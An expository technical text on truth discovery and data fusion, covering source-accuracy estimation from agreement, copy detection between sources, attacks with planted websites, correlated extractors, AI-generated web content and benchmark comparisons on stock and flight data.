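It may seem surprising that anyone can measure accuracy without a single known answer. For items with two possible values, a short calculation shows how. Suppose that sources err independently and that each is equally accurate whichever value is true. Two sources agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *A*₁*A*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂). Let *c*₁₂ be the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. It factorises:

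*c*₁₂ = (2*A*₁ − 1)(2*A*₂ − 1).

One pair of sources is not enough, because different accuracies can have the same product. An agreement rate of 66% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, but also 0.82 and 0.75. A third source adds two more equations, one for each new pair, and combining all three isolates each accuracy:

(2*A*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃/*c*₂₃.

For example, sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have agreement rates of 0.66 (Sources 1 and 2), 0.58 (1 and 3) and 0.54 (2 and 3). The values of *c* are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so *A*₁ = (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for Sources 2 and 3.

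*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses these equations for weak supervision, in which developers label training data with many rough rules instead of by hand. It solves them for every group of three rules and takes the mean or median of the results, which requires no loop.

The method needs a lot of data because small errors in the agreement rates cause large errors in the estimated accuracies. In the example, with 1,000 shared items, the standard error of the estimate of *A*₁ is about 7.6 percentage points. Checking Source 1 against 1,000 known answers would give a standard error of 0.9 points. Matching that with agreement alone would take more than sixty times as many items, though additional sources would help. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves an upper limit on the error of a related three-source method. The limit falls with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving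 it takes sixteen times as much data.

Independence matters even more than sample size, because more data cannot fix correlated errors. Suppose Sources 2 and 3 still have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 but share many of their mistakes, and therefore agree 75% of the time instead of 54%. Then *c*₂₃ is 0.5, and the formula gives accuracies of 0.66, 1.00 and 0.75. Source 1, the most accurate, now appears the least accurate, and Source 2 appears perfect although it is wrong 30% of the time.

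*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports the same reversal among 13 AI agents built on five base models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest group was six agents built on the same model, with accuracies between 0.43 and 0.49. Four agents built on another model scored between 0.76 and 0.83. Established truth discovery methods ranked the weak group as the most reliable because its members agreed so often, and these methods did worse than a majority vote. The same code worked properly on independent agents, which suggests that the shared errors caused the failure.

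### The mirror solution

The three-source formula gives the square of 2*A* − 1, so each source has two possible accuracies, one for each square root. In the example, the positive roots give accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the negative roots give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. Both sets produce the same agreement rates, because two sources that are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question agree as often as two that are usually right. Replacing every accuracy *A* with 1 − *A*, and every inferred answer with its opposite, therefore fits the claims equally well, however many claims there are.

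Methods exclude this mirror solution by assuming that sources are mostly better than chance. Some include this assumption explicitly, as a prior probability that favours high accuracy. Others include it implicitly by starting from a majority vote, because a loop that starts there usually ends near the majority's answers. Outside knowledge can also rule out the mirror solution. For example, if most flights are on time, a solution in which most are delayed must be wrong.

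Pasternack and Roth (2010) tested several methods on a question where the majority was wrong by design. They took 694 words with different British and American spellings and treated the British spelling as the truth. They counted each article in a set of British and American texts as its author's claim that the spellings in it were correct. American spellings were far more common, so a majority vote chose the British form only 13.5% of the time. Investment and full TruthFinder did worse, at 9.4% and 7.9%, because both gave more weight to authors who used the majority's American spellings. A simplified TruthFinder did best, at 41.9%.

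Giving the methods the correct spelling of 100 of the words made little difference by itself. Pasternack and Roth then added a rule that related words share a spelling, so that "colour" implies "colourful". With both the known spellings and the rule, Investment reached 73.6% and a variant called PooledInvestment reached 80.7%. The rule alone lowered PooledInvestment to 6.2% because it spread the American spellings more effectively. A few known answers can therefore move a method to the other solution, but only if the method has a way to extend them to the remaining items.

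Correct answers can be in the minority even without such a design. The survey by Li, Gao and colleagues cites a task in which 62% of the correct responses came from only one or two of the 18 programs extracting facts from text. A method that starts with equal weights has little chance of finding those answers. A source that is reliably wrong can help if it gets a negative weight, but the method must first determine that this source is wrong and the others are right, which the mirror solution leaves open.

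### Does the loop settle?

A loop could in principle cycle forever, but some methods come with guarantees. A round of expectation-maximisation never lowers the probability that the model assigns to the observed claims. Dawid and Skene call it "a slow but sure way" to fit their model. Li, Li and colleagues prove that CRH converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the result, if it uses squared distances. They don't prove this for the absolute distances and medians used in the example of Joe, but they report that these work well in practice.

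Other methods are less stable. Waguih and Berti-Équille ran 3-Estimates, a method that rates both the sources and the difficulty of the items, 100 times on data about books. At one setting, its precision varied from run to run, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.921 to 0.959. TruthFinder's precision on the same data hardly changed when they varied the starting trust from 0 to 0.99.

Convergence is not evidence that the answers are true. In the birthplace example, the loop converges whether the tie for Gandhi is broken in favor of Source 2 or Source 3. A model that treats both values alike assigns the mirror solution the same probability as the original, so how well a solution fits the data cannot show that the method has reached the wrong one.

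### Sources with few claims

Averaging the confidence of a source's claims unintentionally favours sources with few claims. A website with two claims, both accepted, would get a perfect score. The Sums method adds up the confidence of all a source's claims instead, which favours sources that make many claims. A source with 1,000 claims and 10% accuracy would score higher than one with 100 claims and 90% accuracy.

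Pasternack and Roth (2010) proposed a compromise, Average·Log, which multiplies the average by the logarithm of the number of claims. If two sources are both 90% accurate, one with 100 claims scores twice as high as one with ten. A source with 1,000 claims and 10% accuracy scores only a sixth as high as one with 100 claims and 90% accuracy. But a source with one claim scores 0, since the logarithm of 1 is 0.

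Confidence-aware methods, which the survey also covers, estimate a range for each source's reliability instead of a single number, and can use the low end of that range as the source's rating. With a 95% Wilson interval, the low end is 0.34 for a source that is right on two claims out of two, and 0.83 for one that is right on 90 out of 100. The smaller source can raise its rating by making more correct claims.

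Another remedy is to give a source some trust in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, used the Dawid-Skene model to combine labels from crowd workers and in-house experts. The experts had no track record in the crowd data, so they started with a record equivalent to 50 correct counts. This prevents a few early disagreements with the crowd from ruining an expert's rating, but misplaced trust takes many observed errors to correct.

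When there are few claims, the final answers are also uncertain, even if the output is a single value. ETCIBoot, a method described in Berti-Équille's encyclopedia entry, estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each inferred value.

### Subjects and difficulty

Most methods give each source a single accuracy for all subjects. This is misleading when a source is much more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose a sports website is right 95% of the time about match results and 55% of the time about players' birth dates, and covers both equally. Its average accuracy is 75%, which gives it a weight of 1.10 on every yes-or-no item. The correct weights would be 2.94 for results and 0.20 for birth dates, so using the average gives the site too little weight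 on results and too much on birth dates.

The obvious remedy is to treat the website as several sources, one for each subject or attribute. The survey describes some methods that use groups of items chosen beforehand and others that learn the topics from the wording of questions. *Truth finding by reliability estimation on inconsistent entities for heterogeneous data sets* adds that a source may update some entries more often than others, so its reliability can vary between objects as well as between attributes. But splitting a source leaves fewer claims for estimating each accuracy. An even split into ten subjects makes the standard error of each estimate about three times as large, so splitting helps little when a source is small.

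*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that store facts in a common memory. Its system keeps a separate trust score for each domain, partly because participants can attack a reputation system by exploiting their standing. The system also avoids the loop, because the memory must accept or reject each new claim immediately, without waiting for a calculation over all the data.

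Items differ in difficulty too. A source that answers only easy questions can earn a high accuracy that it doesn't deserve. GuessLCA, another model from *Latent Credibility Analysis*, addresses this by assuming that a source knows the answer with probability *H* and otherwise guesses. The probability of a correct claim is

*H* + (1 − *H*)*g*,

where *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. One way to set *g* is to use the share of sources that give the value, on the assumption that guessers follow the crowd. On an item where 90% of sources give the true value, a source that knows 30% of the answers is right 93% of the time, and one that knows nothing is right 90% of the time. Success on such items is weak evidence of knowledge. If only 20% of sources give the true value, the two are right 44% and 20% of the time, so a correct claim is much more informative.

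*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the GLAD model for the same purpose. GLAD sets the probability that a source labels an item correctly to 1/(1 + e^(−*ab*)), where *a* is the source's ability and *b* is how easy the item is. If *b* is close to zero, even an able source is right only slightly more than half the time, so a mistake on that item barely lowers its estimated ability. But GLAD must also estimate how easy each item is, and an item with only three claims provides very little information about that.

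### Known answers and facts about sources

A few known answers can help more than a better formula. They show directly which sources are accurate, and they can rule out the mirror solution. To use them, a probabilistic model only has to fix the probability of each known answer at 1 and run the loop as usual on the remaining items.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied a Dawid-Skene model to two language models' classifications of how programmers used AI. It used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates of the category shares and error rates, and chose priors under which the models were more likely to be right than wrong. With only two sources, agreement alone cannot determine how accurate each one is, so the result depends heavily on the human labels and the priors.

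In Berti-Equille's experiments with 13 AI agents, 20 labelled questions were enough to change which approach was best. On three of the four tests, choosing the single agent that did best on those questions gave more accurate answers than any method of combining all 13. The agents' accuracies differed widely, which helps explain this. If two agents have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.47, the standard error of their difference on 20 questions is about 14 percentage points, less than half the real gap. Twenty questions are too few to reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.76, but choosing the worse of those two agents would lower accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

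*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, when language models grade other models' answers, using a limited number of labels to calibrate the whole panel usually works better than using them to select the most accurate judges. This is compatible with Berti-Equille's result, because the paper assesses predicted probabilities and Berti-Equille counts correct answers. A poor judge with predictable errors can still improve a probability once someone has measured those errors.

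Known facts about a source can also help, especially when it has made few claims. In *Making Better Informed Trust Decisions with Generalized Fact-Finding*, Pasternack and Roth add these facts to the loop, along with how certain a source sounds and how similar the claims are. For example, if authors with doctorates in the subject have been more accurate on other items, a new author with one can start with a higher weight. Pasternack and Roth report significantly better results than with the original methods on both real and partly artificial data.

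### Extraction errors mistaken for source errors

When a program reads claims from web pages, a correct page can get a bad rating because the program misread it. The error then spreads through the loop, since the page's lower weight affects every other item it covers. *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google's proposal for rating websites, separates extraction errors from source errors by adding a hidden variable. Its model estimates both whether a value is true and whether the page really states it. The loop estimates each extraction program's error rates together with the accuracy of the sources.

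Several programs reading the same page provide the evidence. Suppose each of three independent programs finds a stated fact 80% of the time and wrongly reports an unstated one 10% of the time. If only one program reports that a page gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace, the ratio of the probabilities is

(0.8/0.1) × (0.2/0.9)² ≈ 0.4.

If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the page really makes the claim is about 28%, so the claim should count only slightly against the page. If two of the programs report the claim, the ratio rises to about 14 and the chance to 93%, so the mistake is probably in the page. But programs that share a flaw can misread a page in the same way, and the model would then attribute their error to the page.

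## Detecting sources that copy from each other

A *copier* is a source that takes some or all of its claims from another source. In a majority vote, a copier adds a vote without adding evidence. Copiers do more harm to methods that infer accuracy from agreement, because a copier agrees with the source it copies whether or not the copied claims are true.

Copying can make the three-source formula rank the best source last. Suppose Source 1 is right about 90% of yes-or-no items, Source 2 is right about 70%, and Source 3 copies everything from Source 2. Source 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, so *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are both 0.32. Sources 2 and 3 always agree, so *c*₂₃ is 1. The formula then gives (2*A*₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32/1, which puts Source 1's accuracy at 66%, and it puts the accuracy of Sources 2 and 3 at 100%. A vote weighted by these estimates always follows Sources 2 and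 3, so it is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for Source 1 alone.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with up to 100 sources, four fifths of them copiers. Methods that estimated each source's accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote.

Copied errors also have consequences outside simulations. Srivastava, a co-author of the paper, gives an example in a set of lecture slides. A 2002 *Chicago Tribune* story about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced years later on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website and spread through Google News and Bloomberg as if it were new. The airline's share price fell from $12.50 to $3. A trader who counted outlets would have found several reports that all came from the same old article.

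### Why shared mistakes point to copying

The central idea of the 2009 paper is that independent sources often agree on an item's true value but seldom on the same false one, because an item has one true value and many false ones. Srivastava explains this with lists of American presidents. Two lists that both begin with Washington, Adams, Jefferson and Madison may be independent, since both are correct. But if both put Benjamin Franklin second, John F. Kennedy third and Abraham Lincoln fourth, they very likely have a common origin.

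Dong and colleagues turn this into a probability by comparing how likely the observed claims are if two sources are independent with how likely they are if one copies from the other. Let *ε* be the error rate of an independent source, *n* the number of equally likely false values, and *c* the copying rate, which is the probability that a copier takes a given claim from its original instead of finding the value itself.

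Two independent sources both give the true value with probability (1 − *ε*)². They give the same false value with probability *n* × (*ε*/*n*)², or *ε*²/*n*. Call the remaining probability, that they give different values, *D*. If one source is a copier, then with probability *c* the two claims are the same claim, which is true with probability 1 − *ε* and false with probability *ε*. With probability 1 − *c* the copier works independently, and the earlier probabilities apply. Dividing the probability under copying by the probability under independence gives the strength of each kind of evidence:

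| Claims on one item | If independent | If one copies | Ratio | Ratio for *ε* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − *ε*)² | *c*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *ε*)² | 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − *ε*) | 1.2 |
| Same false value | *ε*²/*n* | *cε* + (1 − *c*)*ε*²/*n* | 1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε* | 400.2 |
| Different values | *D* | (1 − *c*)*D* | 1 − *c* | 0.2 |

If the items are independent, the ratios multiply. With *α* as the prior probability that the two sources are dependent, the odds of dependence after comparing all shared items are

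*α*/(1 − *α*) × (product of the ratios over the items that both sources cover).

A prior probability of copying of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. Three shared true values raise the odds to 0.25 × 1.2³ = 0.43, a probability of about 0.30. One shared false value raises them to 100, a probability of about 0.99. Each disagreement divides the odds by five, so three disagreements would bring the probability back below 0.5.

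These figures assume, often wrongly, that all sources have the same error rate. Under that assumption, twenty shared true values would raise the probability of dependence to about 0.91, although two good reference works could easily agree on twenty facts without copying. With an error rate of 1% for such sources, the same values raise it only from 0.20 to 0.23. The full model therefore uses a separate accuracy for each source.

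The other assumption is that false values are equally common. If two mistaken sources make the same mistake with probability *q*, the ratio for a shared false value becomes 1 − *c* + *c*/(*εq*). In the earlier example where one false value accounts for 80% of errors, *q* is about two thirds. The ratio then falls from 400 to 6.2, and one shared mistake gives a probability of dependence of only 0.61. Two pages that both give Everest's old height have probably not copied from each other, but two that transpose the same digits probably have.

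### Discounting copied votes

Deleting every suspected copier would waste evidence, because a copier may check some claims or add its own. Dong and colleagues instead count each vote in proportion to the probability that the source gave the value independently. They take the sources that support a value one at a time and give each source *S* the factor

*I*(*S*) = product of 1 − *c* × Pr(*S* and *S*′ are dependent), over the sources *S*′ already counted.

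For example, suppose three sources support a value, every pair has a 0.4 probability of dependence, and *c* is 0.8. The first source counts as 1 vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46, for a total of 2.14. An exact calculation gives 2.08, but it has to consider every possible pattern of who copied whom, and there are 25 patterns for only three sources. The paper proves that the shortcut never falls below the exact count and never exceeds it by more than 50%.

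In a weighted vote, the factor multiplies the source's weight. In the earlier example, ten agreeing sources with accuracy 0.9 gave odds of about 3.5 billion to one. If every pair of sources is certainly dependent and *c* is 0.8, the ten votes shrink to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or about 1.25 votes, and the odds fall to about 16 to one.

### Finding out who copied whom

Shared mistakes show that two sources are connected, but not which one copied the other. Accuracy can help identify the copier, because copied claims should be about as accurate as the rest of the original source. If the shared claims are much more or less accurate than the rest of a source's claims, that source probably copied them.

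When each source has its own accuracy, let *A* be the accuracy of the supposed copier. The ratio is then 1 − *c* + *c*/*A* for a shared true value and 1 − *c* + *cn*/(1 − *A*) for a shared false one. Suppose one source has an accuracy of 0.9 and the other 0.6, again with *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100. If they share nine true values and one false one, the evidence favours the weaker source as the copier by about 5 to 1. If they share six true values and four false ones, it favours the stronger source by about 33 to 1.

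When both sources are equally accurate, the two directions of copying get the same probability. This happens when one source copies everything from the other, since it then has the same accuracy. The direction hardly matters in this case, because counting either source in full and discounting the other gives the same total.

### Five researchers' affiliations

The paper's main example has five sources that name the employers of five database researchers. Only Source 1 is right about all of them. Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, and Source 5 introduces an error of its own. (MSR is Microsoft Research, MS is Microsoft, and UW and UWisc are the universities of Washington and Wisconsin.)

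| | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. TruthFinder accepts everything that Source 3 claims.

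The method repeatedly estimates which values are false and which sources copy, because each estimate depends on the other. It must account for copying in the first round. Otherwise, the three connected sources win the first vote and their shared mistakes are accepted as true, which removes the best evidence that they copy.

Dong and colleagues first run a version that ignores differences in accuracy between sources. It initially gives Sources 1 and 2 a 0.87 probability of dependence, because they share three values, and gives each pair among Sources 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 0.99. For Halevy, Google gets 1.30 votes and UW gets 1.24, so Google is taken as true. Sources 1 and 2 then share only true values, and their probability of dependence drops to 0.18. (The settings used above would give about 0.02, so the example evidently uses others.) Google's total rises to 1.85. The answer for Carey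 is still wrong, because BEA gets 1.25 votes while UCI and AT&T get one each.

The full model also estimates accuracy, starting at 0.8 for every source:

| Round | Accuracy of Source 1 | Accuracy of Source 2 | Accuracy of Source 3 | Score of UCI for Carey | Score of BEA for Carey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
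| 4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2.51 | 2.14 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 4.73 | 1.47 |

Source 1 gains credit for its values for DeWitt and Halevy, and by round 4 its weight is great enough to correct Carey's affiliation to UCI. The final accuracy estimates are close to the true values of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. *Data Fusion*, a later account of the method by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives a worked example for Sources 1 and 2, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.6. The two sources share three true values and disagree on two others, which gives a 92% probability that they are independent.

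The version that ignores source accuracy always converges. The full model may not, because changing the accepted values can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which can change the accepted values back. The researchers stop the loop when it oscillates.

### The bookstore test

The real data came from AbeBooks, a website that lists books from many online sellers. Dong and colleagues used 24,364 listings of 1,263 computer science books from 877 bookstores and tried to find each book's full list of authors. A book had four different author lists on average, and as many as 23. Their gold standard was the author lists printed on the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

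| Method | Precision | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Source accuracy alone | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Copying alone | 0.83 | 28.3 |
| Accuracy and copying | 0.87 | 185.8 |
| Accuracy, copying and similarity between values | 0.89 | 197.5 |

With 100 books, a difference of 0.01 between two scores is one book, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain. The gain over voting is much better supported. The researchers looked up all 143 books on which voting disagreed with the method that combines accuracy and copying. The combined method was correct for 119 books and voting for 15.

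The answers improved in the test, but it couldn't confirm that the detected copying was real, because nobody knew which bookstores copied. The model flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of stores that had at least ten books in common as likely copying. Some of these pairs may match by coincidence, since most of the errors in the majority vote were missing authors, and two stores can independently decide to list only the first author.

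The most copied stores were not especially reliable. Ten stores each had more than ten likely copiers, and they listed 460 books on average, compared with 28 for all stores. The mismatch between size and quality was largest at a store that listed over a thousand books but had an estimated accuracy of 0.55. A majority vote among the ten stores had a precision of only 0.58.

### Planted sources

A method that discounts copies should also resist someone who sets up many websites to spread a false claim. Dong and colleagues simulated such an attack with 25 honest sources, only five of them independent. The attacker controlled one leading source and a growing number of followers, which all gave the same false value on the targeted items. On the other items, the followers copied the leader at a fixed rate and otherwise gave random values.

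| Leader's other claims | Followers' copying rate | Planted sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half wrong, or all correct | 100% | More than 1,000 to change one item |
| Half wrong | 80% | About 500 to change one item |
| Half wrong | 50% | 6 to change one item, at most 100 to change 50 |
| All correct | 80% | 4 to change one item, more than 700 to change five |

Exact copies barely help the attacker. However, if followers copy only half of their claims, their many disagreements make them look independent, and six sources are enough. The four-source attack instead relies on sources that are right about nearly everything else. They receive high weights, and most of what they share is true and therefore weak evidence of copying. The attack is hard to repeat because each additional planted falsehood adds another shared mistake.

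A better formula might not fix this. Four accurate sources that contradict a larger group could be attackers or the only ones to have noticed an error, and the claims alone aren't enough to tell which. The researchers point out that these results also mean a few good sources can correct a widely repeated mistake.

### Using the history of updates

A single snapshot of the data doesn't show whether a source is wrong or just out of date. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava also use the dates on which sources change their data. A website that repeatedly makes the same changes as another after a delay, including the mistaken ones, is probably copying it. But a slow website that does its own research also changes late, so the method separately estimates how many real changes a source catches, how often its updates are correct, and how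 quickly it makes them.

The method detects copying with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something that moves between unobserved states over time. At any time, a pair of sources is in one of five states. The two may be independent, or either one may be a copier of the other, and the copier may or may not be copying at that moment. The model therefore allows for a source that copies in some weeks and does its own research in others.

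The researchers tested this on listings of Manhattan restaurants, which they collected from 12 websites eight times between January and March 2009. They telephoned the 467 restaurants that at least one site had removed and found that 280 had closed. Google Maps still listed 228 of the closed ones.

Of the restaurants that the full method marked as closed, 86% had closed, and it found 87% of all closed restaurants. Without copy detection, these figures were 83% and 88%, so most of the benefit came from modelling how promptly and correctly sites update. The method classified 12 of the 66 pairs of sites as involving copying, but the evidence is circumstantial. For example, one supposed copier, FoodBuzz, formatted its addresses in many different ways and added restaurants after they had closed.

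### Chains and common origins

The 2009 model examines each pair of sources separately. If two websites both copy from a third, they share its mistakes, and the model is likely to classify one as copying from the other. The same happens with the first and last sites in a chain, where each site copies only from the one before it. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, adds a second stage that looks for the smallest set of copying links that explains the shared data. It first accepts the links that account for most of that data, then checks whether each remaining pair still shares more than those links would produce.

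Copy detection methods also use evidence beyond the values themselves. If a bookstore lists one book's author as "Loshin, Peter" and the next as "Jonathan Lazar", it may have copied the entries from two stores that format names differently. It can also be a clue when two stores list the same obscure books.

On the AbeBooks data, the second stage reduced the number of pairs with apparent copying from 1,553 to 465. A test on 18 weather websites used a partial answer key of 14 copying links. The 2009 model found 43% of these links, and half of those it reported were correct. The new method reached 79% on both measures. However, the key is weak because only five of the links came from statements on the websites or from their source code. The researchers inferred the other nine from large overlaps in the data, which is similar to the evidence the method uses.

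### Correlation without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying from each other. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma et al., 2015) gives the example of five programs that extract facts from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four of them produce the false statement that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who administered his oath of office. Three of the four use similar extraction patterns, so they tend to make errors on the same sentences.

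The method measures how often a group of sources gives the same true statements and how often it gives the same false ones, then compares each rate with the rate expected if the sources were independent. Each of the three similar programs finds two thirds of the true statements, so if they were independent, all three would find the same true statement about 30% of the time. They do so 50% of the time. The method would accept the statement about Roberts if it assumed independence, but with the measured correlations it gives the statement a probability of 0.37 and rejects it.

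Sources can also be negatively correlated. One of the five programs extracts facts only from the summary box on the Wikipedia page, while others use the main text, so they rarely find the same facts. The first program's failure to report a fact from the main text is weak evidence against that fact. A method that requires wide agreement would reject many true statements.

Pochampally and colleagues found that modelling correlations between sources raised the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of true statements found, by an average of 5.2% on three data sets. But they calculated the correlations from the gold standard, which most users would not have. The number of possible groups of sources also doubles with each additional source, so the method has to approximate when there are many sources.

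### Comparing millions of pairs

The basic method of copy detection is slow because it compares every pair of sources on every shared item and repeats this in every round. A collection of 3,182 bookstores contains about five million pairs. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues) describes a faster method that uses an index listing, for each value, the sources that give it. The program starts with the values that would be the strongest evidence of copying, ignores pairs that share nothing important, and stops examining a pair once the conclusion is clear.

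In one example, two sources give the same wrong capitals for New Jersey, New York and Florida: Atlantic, New York and Miami. Any two of these shared mistakes are enough to conclude that copying occurred. In later rounds, the program rechecks only the pairs of sources whose evidence has changed. On the collection of 3,182 bookstores, the running time fell from more than three hours to about eight seconds. On a smaller set of books with known answers, precision stayed at 0.89.

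### Copying in prose

Li and colleagues explain that programs for detecting copied text instead compute a short code, or fingerprint, for every sequence of a few consecutive words and compare documents that share enough fingerprints. To save space, one technique keeps only the smallest fingerprint in each window of neighbouring ones. With five-word sequences and windows of four fingerprints, it always detects a shared passage of eight words or more.

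Fingerprinting works well for syndicated news, where many websites print the same agency report with few changes. It fails for paraphrase, because changing every fifth word leaves no five-word sequence intact. Fingerprints also don't measure whether the text is true, so a long quotation from a law counts as much as a long passage of errors.

A false claim can survive paraphrase, so the 2009 model could in principle be applied to facts that a program extracts from the text. But a shared mistake is strong evidence of copying only after someone has recognised it as a mistake, and an assistant usually compares its pages on one question without knowing the answer. Suppose two sources with an accuracy of 0.8 give the same value, and that value is as likely to be false as true. The model's ratio is then about 1.4, which raises the probability of dependence from 0.20 to only 0.27.

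An assistant could get more evidence of copying by comparing whole passages instead of single answers. Two articles about Everest may also give the date of the survey, the names of the surveyors and the depth of the snow, and they could share an error on any of these data items. If both cite the same press release or credit the same news agency, the assistant doesn't need statistics to tell that they share a source. A running record of past copying between websites would also help.

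### Pages written by AI

Language models make paraphrasing easy, and they are also a new kind of shared source. If two publishers ask the same model about the same subject, their pages may repeat the same false statement in different words, although neither publisher has seen the other's page. Their errors are correlated without copying, like those of the programs that misread Obama's page, and neither fingerprints nor a search for the original page would reveal the connection. An attacker could also use a model to give each planted website different filler, the disguise that let six sources succeed in the 2009 simulation.

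AI-written text is now common enough to matter when detecting copied sources. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

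The share of pages containing AI text is lower on more prominent websites. It was 11.6% on the websites most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. If ten pages were drawn at random, the chance that at least two contained AI text would be about 33% for the most central group and about 81% for the least central. The share is also lower on government and university websites than on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

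These figures measure how people produce text, not how much of it repeats the same claims, so they are a poor measure of how much sources depend on each other. A reporter who uses a model to polish an original article still adds an independent source, while someone who rewrites a press release by hand does not. AI text does, however, weaken the common shortcut of treating differently worded pages on unrelated websites as independent confirmation.

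## How well the methods do on real data

The stock and flight study by Li and colleagues compared sixteen methods on two large collections of data from the live web. They chose these subjects because wrong values can do real harm, so they expected the data to be fairly clean, but it was not. On the days they examined most closely, no method beat a plain majority vote on both collections.

### What the websites disagreed about

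The stock data covered 16 attributes of 1,000 stocks, and the flight data covered 6 attributes of 1,200 flights. The researchers collected stock data an hour after the market closed each day, so that sites would not differ because a price had just moved. They treated times up to ten minutes apart as equal, and allowed numbers to differ by up to 1% of the attribute's median value.

Sources gave an average of 3.7 different values for each stock item, and only 17% of items had a single value. Excluding StockSmart, a site that had stopped updating five weeks earlier, raised that share to 37%. Flight data was more consistent, with an average of 1.45 values per item and a single value for 61% of items.

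To find the causes, the researchers checked 25 items by hand in each collection, 20 chosen at random and the five with the most values:

| Cause of disagreement | Stock | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous meaning | 46% | 33% |
| Out-of-date value | 34% | 11% |
| Plain error | 11% | 56% |
| Confusion between two stocks | 6% | – |
| Wrong unit | 3% | – |

These shares are rough, since the 11% for plain errors on stocks represents only four cases. The ambiguous items included dividends, which some sites gave per quarter and others per year, and departure times, which could mean leaving the gate or taking off. In the unit error, a site reported 76 billion where the majority had 76 million.

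Average source accuracy was .86 for stocks and .80 for flights. Accuracy ranged from .54 to .97 among the stock sites, except for StockSmart at .06, and from .43 to .99 among the flight sites. Well-known sites were accurate but did not cover every item. Google Finance had an accuracy of .94 and covered 82% of the items. Airport websites also averaged .94, but each covered about 3% of the items because an airport lists only its own flights.

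### The scores

The detailed results are for one randomly chosen day in each collection, July 7 for stocks and December 8 for flights. AccuFormatAttr did best on stocks. It estimates a separate accuracy for each site on each attribute, and it counts a rounded value such as "8M" as partial support for 7,528,396. AccuCopy, which estimates accuracy and discounts likely copies, did best on flights.

| Approach | Precision on Stock | Precision on Flight |
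|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | .908 | .864 |
| Majority vote with known copiers removed | .923 | .927 |
| AccuFormatAttr | .930 | .833 |
| AccuCopy | .892 | .943 |
| AccuCopy with known accuracies and copiers | .958 | .960 |

The best method on each collection did worse than voting on the other. Of the fifteen methods other than voting, five beat it on stocks and four others beat it on flights. Someone who picked the best method on stocks and used it on flights would have scored three percentage points lower than by voting.

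The results over the whole month are more encouraging. AccuFormatAttr averaged .941 on stocks and .956 on flights, compared with .922 and .887 for voting. AccuCopy averaged .884 and .987. The December day was the worst of the month for both methods on flights, so the single-day table understates how well they usually do on that data.

Removing copiers by hand worked nearly as well as the best automatic methods. The researchers grouped related sites using signs such as identical page layouts, partners' logos and search forms embedded from another site. The groups contained 13 of the 55 stock sites and 16 of the 38 flight sites. Keeping one site from each group and taking a majority vote beat all but two of the automatic methods on stocks and all but one on flights.

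The last row of the table is a ceiling that a user could not expect to reach, because Li and colleagues measured the "known" accuracies against the same gold standard that they then used to score the method. The gap between this row and the others still suggests how much the methods lose by misjudging their sources.

Using only the best single site would also have worked well, if one knew which site it was. On stocks, one site gave the correct value for 93% of the items, as many as the best method. On flights, the best site was correct for 91%, about three points less than AccuCopy.

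### When estimates make things worse

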